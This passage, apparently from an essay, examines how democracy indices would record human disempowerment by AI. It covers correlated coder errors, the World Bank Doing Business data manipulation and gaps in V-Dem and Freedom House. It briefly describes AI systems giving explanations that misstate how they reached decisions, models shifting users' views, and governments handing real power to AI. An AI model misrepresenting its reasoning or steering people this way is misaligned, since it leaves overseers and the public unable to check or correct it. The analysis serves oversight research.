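Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues worry that people who consult a few similar models will frame problems in similar ways. They cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's stated views toward the model's. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues were writing about public debate, but the same effect would damage a panel of coders, whose value depends on independent judgment.

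A standard formula shows how much. If the errors of *n* equally reliable coders have a correlation of ρ with one another, the panel is only as informative as this number of independent coders:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If coders' errors have a correlation of 0.5, five coders provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and twenty provide as much as 1.9. V-Dem's model assumes that errors are independent, so it would treat the extra agreement as a sign of accuracy and produce uncertainty intervals that are too narrow. An update to a popular AI assistant could also shift every coder's ratings in the same year. Like any bias that all coders share, this shift would look like a real change in the world.

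Democracy indices have a related problem, since a government that censors the press also deprives coders of information. But coders generally know when a country is secretive, and the secrecy is itself evidence for a low score. Problems with AI-supplied information would be harder to notice. An agency could publish a clear, detailed, AI-written explanation for every refusal, and a coder's assistant could summarize each one accurately, but the explanations might still be wrong about how the system reached its decisions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that courts have established ways to question a human official, such as cross-examination under oath, but no reliable way to confirm that the reasoning a model displays is the reasoning it used.

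The index's staff could ask coders which sources they used, and have a randomly chosen group work without AI. They could also rely more on evidence that doesn't pass through an AI model, such as interviews with claimants and planted errors. These steps would cost money and shrink the pool of willing coders. The group working without AI would also be useful only while people could still find good information without it.

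### Pressure on the people who publish scores

Once a rating matters, the people it describes want to influence it, as India's government did with its democracy rankings. The best-documented case is *Doing Business*, a World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. According to Verdict, leaders including David Cameron, Narendra Modi and Vladimir Putin set national targets based on the ranking, and the bank made some loans conditional on a country improving its rank.

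The bank hired a law firm to investigate irregularities in the data. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the events from interviews and some 80,000 documents. In 2017 the bank was asking its member countries for more capital, and senior Chinese officials had complained that China's rank of 78th did not reflect its reforms. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th.

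Aides to the bank's president and, later, its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, looked for ways to improve China's ranking. One idea was to add Hong Kong's data, which would have moved China up to 70th. Another was to count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but that would have helped competing countries too. The report's managers changed three data points, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th place.

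The managers had looked for items where a change raised some "reasonable question" and did the "least damage" to other data. One was a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law, which gave the managers a plausible justification for awarding more points.

For the 2020 edition, staff checked Jordan's data and found them correct. The team then altered Saudi Arabia's data so that Saudi Arabia would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was paying the bank for advice under extensive contracts.

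Machen and colleagues stress that they do not accuse any government official of misconduct. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, as Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reported. The World Bank announced in its *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business* (2021) that its board had authorized publication of the investigation. The bank also ended the ranking.

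According to the investigators, the changes came from inside the organization that published the scores, so screening coders for conflicts of interest would not have prevented them. V-Dem's practice of publishing individual ratings gives better protection because outsiders can recalculate a score and notice an unexplained change. The affair is also a reason to avoid rankings. According to the draft, China's regulations had improved, but it dropped seven places because similar countries had improved more.

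An index of disempowerment would share all these weaknesses, and its coders would also have less access to evidence. A democracy coder can read newspapers, talk to opposition politicians and watch an election, but much of the evidence about an AI system belongs to the company that sells it. The study of Claude conversations, for example, depended on data from Anthropic. A supplier that dislikes its scores could cite trade secrets and stop sharing records, without having to falsify anything.

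Legal rights of access would help most. Until they exist, coders should treat a refusal of access as evidence and give a low score for inspection, because people cannot check a system that auditors may not examine.

Agencies could also improve their scores with little effort. If an index rewarded human involvement, an agency might have an official approve every decision without reading it. To rate the practice, a coder would have to find out whether officials consider each decision before approving it.

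### What today's democracy indices would record

Using existing democracy indices would avoid the difficulty of building a new one, but they could miss a loss of human influence that leaves democratic institutions in place. A country could hold free elections and have independent courts and an uncensored press while its ministers ask an AI system which laws to pass, have it write them, and sign the result. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this, writing that democratic processes might persist formally but become less meaningful.

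| What the index rates | What coders would see in this country | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean elections | Accurate counts and no intimidation | The result hardly affects policy |
| Freedom of expression | Critics publish freely | Officials don't need to respond to them |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | Committees question ministers and open investigations | AI drafts both the questions and the answers |
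| Judicial constraints on the executive | Courts rule against the government | Judges rely on the same supplier as the ministers |

V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy could cover this case, because it requires that elected officials "wield political power de facto", and the ministers in this country arguably do not. If coders recorded this by lowering the elected officials component from 1 to 0.5, the EDI would fall from 0.83 to 0.61, assuming scores of 0.9 each for clean elections, association and expression, and 1 for suffrage. But a country can score well on the elected officials component by meeting formal criteria, and every minister in the example won an election.

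Freedom House asks more directly whether elected officials determine government policy, but that question is worth only 4 points out of 100. A country that scored zero on all three questions about the functioning of government and full marks on everything else would have 88 points. Its political rights score would be 28 out of 40 (band 3) and its civil liberties score would be in band 1, so Freedom House would still label it Free.

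The American decline in 2025 does not show that V-Dem can detect such a loss. It happened without any change in the score for clean elections, but coders could point to visible acts, such as withholding money that Congress had approved. In the imagined country, Congress would be busy and no one would have defied it, so coders would have no such acts to point to.

Some scores might even rise. Kulveit and colleagues think an AI-run state could have less petty corruption. If it did, and it also applied the law evenly, coders would be right to raise its score for equality before the law. An increase from 0.80 to 0.95 would add 0.05 to the liberal component and so raise the LDI, while people's influence over the government shrank.

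Disempowerment would probably show up in the indices eventually. If a state that no longer needed its citizens closed newspapers or jailed protesters, coders would lower its score as they would any other government's. But by then, the citizens would already have lost much of their power to object.
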